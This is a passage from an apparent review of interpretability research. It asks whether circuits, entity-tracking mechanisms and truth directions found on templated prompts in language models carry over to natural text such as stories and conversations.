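In Pythia-1.4b, the edges common to all five conditions reached about 12% accuracy in the edge-level test and about 97% in the source-level test. A researcher using the source-level test would conclude that a small shared circuit accounts for nearly all of the model's accuracy, when most of that accuracy depends on connections outside the circuit. Many circuit studies keep whole heads or layers active, as the source-level test does. If a template circuit appears to work on natural text in such a test, connections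 outside the circuit may be responsible.

#### How far this answers the template results

The study undermines the inference that circuits with little overlap are different mechanisms. It doesn't show that different templates share a mechanism, because it varies word frequency and not sentence structure. All the prompts in the main experiment have the same 21-word layout. A second experiment, on subject–verb agreement, also used a single sentence pattern and found transfer efficiencies of 0.94 to 0.99 across three word-frequency bands.

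The team did test one small format change in Pythia-160m by removing the ten filler words. The circuit for the original prompts had an accuracy of 92% on those prompts and 89% on the shorter ones. The circuit for the shorter prompts had an accuracy of 83% on those prompts and 80% on the original ones. Although the overlap between the circuits was only 0.54, each was just three percentage points less accurate on the other's prompts, which also supports a common mechanism.

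Copying is a favorable case, however. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, circuits for variants of a similar copying task transferred in both directions in all nine comparisons, but circuits for variants of IOI did so in only three of 21. At least one of the agreement circuits that Wu and colleagues compared across templates also failed badly on another template's prompt. Redundant routes can explain why two circuits look different, but not a failure like this.

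### The same heads without the same explanation

An older study, *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024), found the reverse: the components match almost perfectly, but the explanation doesn't. It tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on prompts where the circuit should fail. One version inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink away, so both names occur twice. A harder version also adds "Mary sat on a bench", so Mary's name occurs three times.

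Wang and colleagues had tried the first kind of prompt, but only on the full model. The harder version also tests whether the model discards only the most repeated name, in which case it would output "John". The table gives the logit difference between the right and wrong names.

| Prompts | Full model | Original circuit | Circuit with added edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary named once | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
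| Mary named twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Mary named three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The full model does worse on the new prompts but still gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", about eight times as high when "Mary" occurs twice. The original circuit's performance barely drops. When "Mary" occurs three times, the circuit's logit difference is 2.6 times the full model's.

Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. On the original prompts, only John's name repeats, so the circuit includes a path from the second "John" to the heads that detect repetition, but none from a second "Mary". When a researcher runs the circuit and ablates everything outside it, the ablation removes the signal that "Mary" has also repeated, so the circuit suppresses only "John".

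In the full model, both signals get through. One of the S-Inhibition heads attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the circuit it strongly favors "John". A faithful circuit should do worse when the model does, so the circuit's high score is evidence against it as an explanation of how the model handles these prompts.

The team then repeated the original search on the new prompts and found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra edges from the second "Mary" and another 10 from the third. Edge overlap with the original circuit was 92% and 85%. Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well, which is fair as a description of its components.

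The two circuits may not follow the same procedure, however. The added edges help suppress the right answer, so they bring the circuit closer to the full model's behavior by lowering its accuracy. The model must also have some way to choose between two repeated names, and the three original steps don't include one. Nainani and colleagues found a partial explanation in a Previous Token Head that favors whichever name came first, and the model does better when that name is Mary's. But this explanation depends on word order, which isn't part of the original account.

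### Circuits that matter for every task

Shared components are also weak evidence that two circuits are the same mechanism if those components matter for nearly everything the model does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) tested for this on six tasks, including IOI, addition, Boolean logic and science exam questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. If a circuit is specific to addition, ablating it should damage addition more than ablating the circuit for exam questions does.

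Circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward layers were barely specific to their tasks. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With a second search method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits that the first method found for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, while the circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in all six circuits, and 14 of them were feed-forward layers.

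Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific, with differences of 29 and 27 points. But they varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. IOI was an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit did not change accuracy on the task.

Li and Subramani point out that earlier researchers had treated shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, 78% of the heads in the IOI circuit also matter for a task about colored objects. The two tasks may use a common procedure, or the shared heads may be ones that most tasks need. Transfer tests have the same problem. If ablating a circuit found on templates ruins a model's performance on news stories, that is weak evidence of a shared mechanism unless ablating an unrelated circuit of similar size does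 less damage.

Swapping activations is a more specific test than ablation. In their agreement study, Yao and colleagues swapped in activations from a sentence that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural. A component that does general work would have almost the same activation in both sentences, so swapping it should change little. Swapping a component that represents whether the subject is singular or plural should produce a particular wrong answer, such as "are" instead of "is", which general damage to the model is unlikely to produce consistently.

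### Circuits that combine several mechanisms

Another uninformative reason a circuit can transfer well is that it contains more than one mechanism. For example, Rai and colleagues found a circuit on a mixture of addition and box problems, but only 28% of its edges were in both tasks' separate circuits. To avoid such combinations, they propose scoring each edge on each prompt, grouping prompts with similar scores, and searching for a circuit in each group. In GPT-2 small, this separated a mixture of IOI and copying prompts into seven groups, none of which contained both tasks.

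The method was less successful within tasks. It largely separated the variants in the seven pairs whose circuits had not transferred in either direction, and in four of them the new circuits clearly worked on different variants. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For pairs whose circuits transferred in at least one direction, sorting was not consistently better than random grouping.

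This approach is attractive for natural text because nobody knows in advance which sentences the model handles the same way. But it would probably find only large differences. It also relies on scores that can change without any change in function, so researchers still have to test each group's circuit on the other groups.

Even a large failure of transfer can be hard to interpret. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about that item but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, although the sentences had the same form. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the same three mechanisms can operate throughout a list in different proportions. A circuit that captures mostly one of them would fail where the others matter more, even if the model has no separate mechanism for the eighth item.

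### How precisely to describe a procedure

Researchers can also disagree about whether two computations are different enough to count as separate procedures. A well-known dispute concerns small networks trained on clock arithmetic, in which 8 + 6 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) argued that similar networks can learn two different algorithms. In both, the network represents each number as a point on a circle. If the numbers a and b are at angles θ_a and θ_b, the Clock algorithm adds the angles:

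(cos(θ_a + θ_b), sin(θ_a + θ_b))

The Pizza algorithm adds the coordinates of the points:

(cos θ_a + cos θ_b, sin θ_a + sin θ_b)

The Clock and Pizza algorithms should produce different activations. The Clock result is always the same distance from the center of the circle, while the Pizza result's distance is 2|cos((θ_a − θ_b)/2)|. The Pizza result is therefore far from the center when the two numbers are close together on the circle and at the center when they are opposite.

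Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, checked this in both kinds of network, including trained networks the original team had released. They found the Pizza pattern in both and concluded that the networks use one algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for one algorithm, but describes it abstractly enough to allow for differences in the details.

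The level of description matters just as much for language models. If the procedure is "work out who receives the object", a model follows it whenever it gets the right answer, both in the IOI template and in *Pride and Prejudice*, so the claim that it transfers is too vague to be proved wrong. "Discard the names that occur twice" is specific enough for Nainani and colleagues to show where it fails. To be useful, a claim about transfer has to describe the procedure at this level of detail before the test.

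Sameness can also be a matter of degree. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) compare two networks without first working out what either does. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score near 1 means the two networks are indistinguishable by this comparison.

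They tested the measure on six hand-built methods for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the methods sort the list and two count its items. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. So the measure detected that the sorting methods differ from one another but are more similar to each other than to the counting methods.

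Sun and Toneva also compared a templated task, labeling the words in a list as nouns, verbs and so on, with 100 sentences from web pages. GPT-2's activations on the web sentences had an overall similarity score of 0.48 with its activations on the labeling task, and the score was significantly higher where the next token was a closing bracket or ended a sentence. This fits the idea that the model processes grammar similarly in both settings, but no intervention showed that it used the similar activations in the same way.

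Sometimes only part of a mechanism is the same. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) studied models that accept both text and images, on tasks such as counting the bananas in a written list or in a picture. On average, the circuits for the two versions shared only 18% of their components. The team divided each circuit into parts that process the list or picture, the question and the final answer, then swapped one part at a time between the two versions.

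Swapping the parts that handle the question or the answer between the two circuits made little difference to faithfulness, even though few of their components matched. Swapping the parts that process the list or picture reduced it sharply. The model therefore seems to process the list and the picture differently but handle the question and answer in much the same way. Something similar could be true of templates and natural text. In natural text, a model might use pronouns and dialogue to work out that Elizabeth is the recipient, then copy her name to the output with the same Name Mover Heads that it uses on templates.

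### Results that would show different mechanisms

Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small models on an artificial task to check that their tests could detect a real difference. The task had two rules, and the first token of the prompt indicated which one applied. Under one rule, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy the word after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the rest of the list and answer from a table it had memorized in training.

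Seven models learned both rules. In six of them, ablating the attention heads in the last three layers impaired copying but not memory, and ablating the feed-forward parts of those layers did the opposite. The team then ran their usual search on these six. Circuits from repeated searches for the same rule had an overlap of 0.79 and worked almost perfectly on each other's prompts. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21 and chose the right rule's answer only 58% of the time. Adding one rule's extra edges did not help with the other.

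Ablating some heads might harm a model's predictions in novels but not on templates, while ablating other heads harms them on templates but not in novels. This pattern is much more convincing evidence of two mechanisms than low overlap between the circuits, partly because the second result makes it much less likely that novels are simply harder and so show any damage first. Real models may never separate this cleanly, since two mechanisms can share many components.

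To support a claim that templates and natural text use different mechanisms, each circuit should reproduce the model's behavior on its own kind of text in an edge-level test. Each should also fail on the other kind by much more than circuits from repeated searches fail on each other's prompts. This failure should persist with a second search method, because the first may have missed part of the circuit. Even then, the model could be using the same mechanisms in different proportions.

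Intervening on the variable itself, in this case which name is repeated, would be more decisive. Suppose a model correctly predicts "Mary" in the template and "Elizabeth" in the novel. In the template, inserting activations from a prompt where Mary's name is the repeated one should switch the answer to "John". Suppose the equivalent change in the novel didn't affect the answer, but changing the model's representation of whom Jane was talking to did. The model would then be choosing the recipient by a different procedure in the novel, even if most of the heads were the same.

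## Tracking changing situations in box puzzles and in stories

When Jane Bennet takes Lydia's letter from her pocket-book and gives it to Elizabeth, the letter is no longer in the pocket-book or in Jane's hands. Austen describes the actions and leaves readers to work out the results. Following people and things as their situation changes is called entity tracking. The lists used in research on binding don't test it, because the facts in them, such as Tim loving tea, never change. Most research on the mechanism of entity tracking uses puzzles about objects in labeled boxes. If a model uses the same mechanism to follow the letter, research on the puzzles can explain a good deal about how it reads fiction.

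### Beakers and text adventures

In an influential early study, *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested BART and T5 on text about two small worlds. Both models have an encoder that turns a passage into activations and a decoder that writes the continuation. In Alchemy, people had written instructions for draining, pouring and mixing colored liquids, and the researchers added a fixed opening that lists the contents of each beaker. TextWorld is a program that generates text adventures in which the player opens chests and picks up keys.

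The researchers tuned each model to continue text from one of these worlds. They then trained a linear probe to recover the current situation, such as whether a chest is now empty, from the encoder's activations. The table shows how often the probe got everything right about one item or the whole situation. The first two rows are for T5, and the third gives the best result from several untrained starting models.

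| Model | Alchemy: one beaker | Alchemy: whole situation | TextWorld: one item or pair | TextWorld: whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained and tuned | 75.5% | 14.3% | 96.9% | 53.8% |
| Pretrained only | 74.1% | 4.3% | 94.3% | 38.9% |
| Tuned only | 62.8% | 1.5% | 81.2% | 14.4% |
| No model, assuming nothing changed | 62.7% | 0.0% | 74.1% | 9.7% |

The last row makes the scores for single items much less impressive, because most beakers keep their original contents and a probe can score well without detecting any change. Kim and Schuster (2023) traced most of the reported accuracy to such trivial cases. The probe still beat this baseline, and pretraining on ordinary text contributed more than tuning did.

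Li and colleagues also edited the activations. They took two passages with the same opening, one ending with an instruction to empty the first beaker and the other to empty the second. They then copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second passage into the first. If these activations represent the beaker's current contents, T5 should treat both beakers as empty and stop pouring from either. T5's next instruction was consistent with two empty beakers 75% of the time after the edit, compared with 38% and 29% for the unedited passages.

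This is causal evidence that the activations represent a changed situation, but it comes from the least natural part of the study. To score the continuations automatically, the researchers replaced the human-written instructions with synthetic ones and tuned the models on those. A model tuned on thousands of beaker problems may learn to use information it would not use elsewhere. The probes on untuned models show that some of the information is present before tuning, but the edits don't show whether an untuned model uses it, let alone in a story.

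The edited description comes before the instruction to empty the beaker, and it can represent the result of that instruction only because these encoders process the passage in both directions. Most current language models process text only from left to right, so they must either store the new situation at a later word or compute it when they need it.

### Working through a box puzzle

Kim and Schuster designed the standard box puzzle, which has seven boxes. In an example from *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the first sentence lists what is in each box. The three instructions that follow leave four of the boxes unchanged.

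| After | Box 0 | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening description | apple | peach | clock, jar |
| "Put the watch into Box 1" | apple | peach, watch | clock, jar |
| "Remove the jar from Box 2" | apple | peach, watch | clock |
| "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1" | empty | peach, watch, apple | clock |

The prompt ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to name the peach, the watch and the apple. It could keep something like this table in its activations and update it after every instruction. Or it could work out what is in Box 1 from the earlier sentences only when the last sentence mentions that box.

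Tang and colleagues used two kinds of probe to find out which of these happens, mainly in CodeLlama-13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 trained further on computer code. Both take the activation at the final "the" as input. For each of 100 possible objects, a global probe predicts which of the seven boxes the object is in, if any, while a local probe predicts only whether it is in the box in question. The team scored both probes only on objects that the puzzle mentions, because otherwise a probe could score well by predicting that every object is absent.

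The global probes were right less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. The local probes were right nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. By the end of the prompt, the model represents a good deal about Box 1 but has no complete table that a linear probe can read. The 90% figure somewhat overstates the local probes' success, since they found only 63% of the objects that were in the box, and only 57% of the objects they placed there were actually in it.

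The team also looked for partial tables. If the model updated a box's contents after each instruction, a probe at the box number in "Put the watch into Box 1" should find both the peach and the watch. Probes there found only 29% of the objects present. If the model instead worked through the instructions one layer at a time once it reached the question, the box's earlier contents should be readable in earlier layers than its final contents. But the probes for earlier and final contents did best in about the same layers. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model retrieves the relevant objects in parallel when it reaches the question. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-70B.

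One reason for caution is that these models often get the puzzles wrong, and a model that solves them reliably might do it differently. On puzzles where the box isn't empty, CodeLlama-13B gave the full contents between 2% and 29% of the time, depending on how many instructions affected the box. Llama-3.1-70B, on a set that includes empty boxes, was right 26% to 56% of the time. With two worked examples in the prompt, it reached 91% after one instruction, but the probes weren't run with those examples.

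Results from a simpler puzzle partly address this worry. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, used three boxes that hold a rabbit, a sock and a toy, followed by the instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R". Three of their four models picked the right object at least 99% of the time. The researchers copied in activations from a prompt with a different answer, either at the period after the swap or at the colon just before the answer. If a model had already updated the boxes' contents by the period, the first change should strongly affect its answer, whichever box the question is about. The first change had a limited effect, and the second had a stronger effect for all three boxes.

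The models seem to leave the sock where they first read about it and treat a question about Box R as a question about Box S. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of 672 attention heads were enough to choose the right object 89% of the time, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. This intervention supports the conclusion that Tang and colleagues drew mostly from probes, although some information about the swap was already present before the question.

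There is also a general reason to expect this strategy. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write step-by-step tracking as

sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where sₜ is the situation after event t, xₜ is the text describing the event, and f is the rule for updating. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, passes information only from lower layers to higher ones. If each situation depends on the one before, the model has to compute it in a higher layer, and a long enough story will use up the layers. Looking back at the text avoids this. The limit would apply to a novel as much as to a puzzle, which makes it the best argument that the box results carry over.

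It doesn't settle the matter, because many sequences of events can be combined in far fewer steps. Mozer and colleagues cite a proof that for some tracking problems the number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. A model that writes out its reasoning can also write down the current situation and read it back, which the puzzles above didn't allow.

### Putting things in and taking them out

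Tang and colleagues then compared the circuit used when a box's contents are given in the opening description ("the peach is in Box 1") with the one used when they are given in a later instruction ("Put the watch into Box 1"). Both circuits have four groups of attention heads. The first group links the object to the box number. When the number appears again in the question, the second group attends to its earlier mention. The third passes on the object's position in the text, and the fourth copies the object to the output.

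The two circuits overlap substantially in their last two groups but share very few heads in the first two. Yet when the team replaced one circuit's first group with the other's, the circuit still worked well, and better than after swapping any other group. The directions that carry an object's position are also much the same. Those identified using objects from the description worked equally well for objects from a "Put" instruction, and vice versa.

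Here one procedure clearly runs partly on different components, which makes transfer to stories more plausible. If the model can handle a new sentence form by using different heads in a shared procedure, it might handle "she slipped the letter into the drawer" the same way. But even with the shared procedure, CodeLlama-13B named the complete contents in only about 19% of these puzzles. It usually gave the objects from the description or those from the instruction, but seldom both.

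#### A tag for removed objects

Removing an object is harder to handle for a model that looks back at the text, because the original statement that the jar is in Box 2 is still there. Tang and colleagues compared each object's score with and without a "Remove" instruction. The instruction raised the scores of most objects, perhaps because it made the task clearer. It raised the removed object's score least, so that object dropped in the ranking, even when the question was about a different box.

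They propose that the model marks the removed object with a tag that makes it a less likely answer. Probes could detect such a tag both at the word "jar" and at the box number in "Remove the jar from Box 2". The team then erased the probes' directions from the activations at each position. Erasing them at "jar" made the model name the jar again, but erasing them at the box number did not. The tag the model uses therefore seems to record that the jar is gone, but not which box it was removed from. One likely reason is that the box number comes after "jar".

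In the original puzzles, this shortcut still gives the right answer because every object appears in only one box. To expose it, the team wrote 300 puzzles for each of three situations where removing the object everywhere gives a wrong answer.

| Situation | Example | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object isn't in the box named | The hat is in Box 3. Remove it from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 49% |
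| Two boxes hold the same kind of object | Boxes 0 and 3 each hold a pill. Remove the one in Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 27% |
| The object comes back | Remove the peach from Box 1. Put it in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 1% |

The percentages show how often the model wrongly left the object out. The examples are shortened, and the actual prompts repeat the object's name each time. Erasing the tag in the failed cases restored the object 59% to 74% of the time in the first two situations, but only 24% of the time in CodeLlama-13B when the object came back. In that situation, the model also has to keep track of the order of the instructions.

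The study predicted errors that nobody had looked for, which few interpretability studies do, and this makes the evidence for the tag much more convincing than the probe results alone would. The first situation is the weakest test, because a person told to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it might assume that the writer had named the wrong box. The situation with the two pills is less ambiguous. The larger model failed less often in all three situations, so the shortcut may matter less in models more capable than these.

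The prediction also applies to fiction. Jane takes the letter from her pocket-book, which removes it, and then gives it to Elizabeth, which puts it somewhere new. A model with an overly broad removal tag might omit the letter when asked what Elizabeth is holding. Llama-3.1-70B almost perfectly handled objects that were removed and then returned, so it might well avoid this mistake. A smaller model might make it, if it attaches the tag in fiction at all.

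### Pronouns and changes that nobody states

Other researchers had found that small models tuned on sequences of rearrangements did combine the steps across layers. Tang and colleagues suspect that their models behaved differently because every instruction names the object it moves. A model that can find the apple by looking for the word "apple" has little need to keep an updated record of where everything is. They did not test this by varying the naming.

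If they are right, box puzzles may be a poor guide to how models handle prose. Austen's sentence refers to the letter only as "it". A writer can also move things without mentioning them. If Jane leaves the house with the pocket-book, the letter goes too, and if she empties the pocket-book onto a table, the letter lands there. Collecting every sentence that contains the word "letter" would miss both changes. With prose, a model might therefore rely more on step-by-step tracking, or it might just make more errors.

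Neither outcome is certain, because the model may still be able to look back when the text uses pronouns or leaves changes unstated. When the model reads "it", attention can bring in information about the letter, and the model could later answer a question by retrieving the activation at "it" as easily as one at "letter". For a letter inside a pocket-book, the model could first look up what contains the letter and then look up where that container went, without keeping a running record.

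The swap puzzles give some evidence against the suggestion. The instruction "Swap the items of Box S and Box R" names neither the rabbit nor the sock, yet the models still didn't apply the swap until the question. But the instruction does name both boxes, and only one swap mattered, so looking back required little computation.

Waiting can also cause errors when a text leaves something for the reader to infer. Mozer and colleagues discuss a story in which Fred takes a day off, gets out his fishing pole and drives to "the bank". Earlier research on Gemma-2-9B found that the model interpreted this as a riverbank only in its deeper layers. The lower layers can't use that interpretation when they process later words, so a question about cash machines can make the model switch to the financial meaning. Newer models make this error much less often. Still, prose constantly depends on inferences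 like this, which the box puzzles don't contain.

### Stories about tidying a room

Models' ability to track things looks very different on a more readable task. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) wrote short narratives about someone tidying a room. For example, Dora might put a book in a basket and then check her phone. The question is always where one of the objects ended up. Stories at the hardest of the five levels have four objects and four places.

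The researchers tested eight Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion, and two models with about 70 billion, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. In one version of the task, the model writes the location. In the other, the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to two continuations. For example, Dora later picks up the photo either from the bag, where she put it, or from the drawer. They also recruited 48 English speakers, who had 40 seconds to read each story.

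People were right 75% of the time when they supplied the location and 79% when they chose between two options. When they supplied it, their accuracy fell from 87% on the simplest stories to 65% on the fourth level, the hardest they saw. How recently the story had mentioned the object made no significant difference. The two largest models were nearly perfect at every level. When the test compared continuations, the Pythia models' accuracy rose from 54% at the smallest size to 90% at the largest, and Drożdż and Heilbron report human-level accuracy starting at 410 million parameters.

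Earlier work with box puzzles had found reliable tracking only in models with at least 7 billion parameters and extensive training on code. The new result suggests that the puzzles underestimated the models. Replacing the objects with invented words like "pothlard", or with unlikely ones like a volcano, changed accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the models weren't relying on knowledge of what people usually keep in drawers.

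However, the stories differ from the box puzzles in task as well as style. To answer a box question, the model has to list everything in one place and leave out any objects that have gone, whereas a story question is about the location of one object. The human-level result for small models also depends on comparing continuations, since the untuned models did no better than chance when they had to write the answer.

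#### Why the right answers don't identify the mechanism

Drożdż and Heilbron acknowledge that their results can't show which algorithm the models use, and they call for tests of whether the circuits from box puzzles also operate in narratives. Their examples show why accuracy isn't enough. At the fourth level, Anna puts a postcard in a box, moves a scarf from a basket to a drawer, finds a watch in the drawer and puts it in the box. A model could correctly locate the postcard by updating the whole scene after every sentence or, once the question is asked, by finding the last sentence that moves the postcard and reading off the place after "into".

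That second rule gives the right answer for all eleven stories that the paper prints for the written-answer task. No object in them moves because its container moves, and when a pronoun replaces an object's name, the name is in the same sentence. In this respect the stories are as explicit as the box puzzles. They also came from templates, with six names, twelve everyday objects and four places. Their language is naturalistic, but the task may be easier than the box puzzles.

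*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) has the same limitation. It uses 192 passages in which one character moves an item, and tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the new location than to the old one. Either strategy could produce that result.

### Reading out a story sentence by sentence

A probe could in principle distinguish the strategies by testing whether it can read the situation after every sentence, before any question is asked. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, attempted this on bAbI, a set of simulated stories in which four people carry three objects between six rooms. The stories leave some changes unstated. For example, if Mary picks up the football in the kitchen and walks to the garden, the football is then in the garden too.

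Liu trained a decoder on activations from the end of each sentence in Qwen2.5-7B. It estimates where each person is and who is holding each object, carrying its estimates forward from one sentence to the next. A fixed rule then gives the location of object o after sentence t:

location(o, t) = location(holder of o, t), if someone is holding it

location(o, t) = location(o, t − 1), if nobody is

The decoder got 98.1% of object locations right across 1,200 test stories. This is not strong evidence that the model keeps track of the whole scene, because the decoder can evidently do the tracking itself, given only a record of what happens in each sentence. Liu also ran the decoder on the input embeddings of the current sentence, the vectors that stand for its words before the model has processed them. These contain no information about earlier sentences, yet the decoder scored 98.5%.

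The same study's lower scores may be more informative. A comparable decoder that couldn't carry estimates forward identified people's locations only 51% of the time and objects' locations 46%. If Qwen2.5-7B stored an updated scene at the end of every sentence, a decoder that reads only that position should do much better. The low scores fit the finding from box puzzles that models don't keep a complete table, and extend it to stories with unstated changes. This is weak evidence, though, because the information could be at other words, in other layers, or in a form that this decoder can't read. Liu also made no interventions.

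### Altered conversations

Conversation adds another difficulty, because speakers often imply facts without stating them. If someone asks whether you left oranges in the garage and you reply that you left the watermelons there, the listener will conclude that you didn't leave any oranges. In *PRAGWORLD*, Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues (2026) made small edits to conversations like this and asked yes-or-no questions about them. Their seven kinds of edit include swapping two objects, negating a verb, and changing "all" to "some" or "and" to "or".

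They made 500 altered conversations by hand from 77 originals, and another 2,114 with help from GPT-4 and a set of editing rules. The originals come from two existing collections, GRICE and CICERO. A program generated the GRICE dialogues, so even the hand-edited set is only partly based on natural-sounding conversation.

On the hand-edited set, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 74% of the questions about original conversations, but it was right about an original and all its altered versions only 49% of the time. That tied for the best result among ten models, all small or old by current standards. The drop is partly unavoidable because several answers have to be right together. Some models also had a strong bias toward one answer. In a separate test of entity tracking, Llama-3.2-1B got 98% of the "no" questions right but only 6% of the "yes" questions.

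Unlike the studies of narratives and bAbI, this one includes interventions. Vashistha and colleagues copied activations from an altered conversation into the original, one layer at a time. In an example with a tuned version of Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, the copied activations had little effect up to layer 16 but sharply raised the probability of the altered answer at layer 17. They also removed the feed-forward part of each layer in turn, which lowered the model's accuracy for some layers and raised it for others.

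These interventions show that certain layers affect the answer, but they are too coarse to show how the model tracks oranges. Copying a whole layer transfers everything that differs between the two conversations, including any answer the model has already computed. A sudden change at layer 17 could occur in a model that looks back over the remarks when it reads the question, or in one that updates its record after every remark.

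### The experiment that is missing

The studies with the most precise interventions use the most artificial text.

| Study | Text | What the reader must infer | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Beaker instructions by people, generated text adventures | Results of actions, such as an empty chest | Edits to a beaker's contents, on synthetic text in tuned models |
| Tang and colleagues | Templated box puzzles | Very little | Swapping positions, erasing removal tags |
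| Oh and Demberg | Templated box puzzles | Which objects a swap moves | Swapping activations before and after the question |
| Drożdż and Heilbron | Templated stories | Very little | None |
| Liu | Simulated stories | Where a carried object goes | None |
| Vashistha and colleagues | Edited dialogues, many of them generated | Facts that speakers imply | Whole layers only |

None of these researchers changed a model's representation of where something is while the model read a story written by a person for other people. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) comes closer in one respect, because it ablates parts of a model and measures the effect on predicting and writing narrative text. But it chose those parts for their connection with "narrativity" (how story-like a text is), so the results don't show how the model keeps track of where an object is.

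The missing experiment would start with a published story in which an object changes hands, and a second version that differs only in where the object ends up. For example, Jane might give a letter to Elizabeth in one version and return it to her pocket-book in the other. A few sentences later, the prompt would ask who has the letter or what is in the pocket-book. Researchers would copy activations between the versions, first at the period that ends the sentence about the letter and then at the last word of the question. If the answers switch only when activations are copied at the question, the model probably doesn't work out where the letter is until then, as with boxes. If copying at the period switches the answers to several different questions, the model has already updated its record of the scene by that point.

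The removal tag allows a more specific test. Suppose Jane burns one letter while another lies in a drawer, and the model omits the second letter when asked about the drawer. Researchers could take the tag's directions from box puzzles and erase them at the word "letter" in the sentence about the burning. If the model then mentions the second letter, it is using the same representation in both kinds of text. If it still omits the letter, but erasing a direction learned from stories fixes the answer, the model is using a different representation in stories.

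The story would have to be one the model hasn't memorized, which rules out *Pride and Prejudice*. Someone would also have to record where each object is after every sentence, and careful readers may disagree about whether a character is still holding a letter two pages later.

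## Whether truth probes trained on simple statements work on realistic text

Labeling a short statement as true or false is much easier than recording every object's location throughout a story. Researchers have therefore trained many probes to distinguish true statements from false ones, often using sentences as simple as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", and tested them on more complex text. These tests measure transfer directly, but in most of them researchers don't intervene on the model.

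### Finding a truth direction

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023), an influential early study, used templated statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. It examined Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

Marks and Tegmark began with activation patching, to find where a model represents whether a statement is true. One prompt ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada", which the model had to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". The other had Toronto in place of Chicago. Copying activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt moved the answer toward "TRUE" when done at the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt. The activations at the name probably represent the city itself, and those at the end of the prompt already contain the answer, so Marks and Tegmark looked for a representation of truth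 at the end of the statement, usually at the period.

They averaged the activations there over the true statements (μ⁺) and over the false ones (μ⁻). The truth direction is the difference:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The probe scores a new statement by how far its activation lies along θ. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean, even though the two sets have almost nothing in common except that some statements in each are true.

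The probes might have been detecting likely text instead of truth. To check, Marks and Tegmark trained other probes to separate likely from unlikely continuations of nonfactual text. These probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones on some datasets, particularly where true statements tend to be unlikely. For example, Llama 2 gives France a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

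They also intervened. They added θ to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model moved toward treating them as true:

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

D is the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE", averaged over statements. An effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations to false statements had an effect of 0.85, and subtracting it from true statements had an effect of 0.97 in the other direction. Logistic regression, a standard way to train a classifier, produced a similarly accurate probe on the Spanish statements, but its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52. A probe's accuracy on new kinds of statements is evidently a poor guide to whether the model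 uses its direction.

The direction for likely text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 even though it made a poor truth probe, which is hard to explain. The statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the experiments can't separate "true" from "commonly believed".

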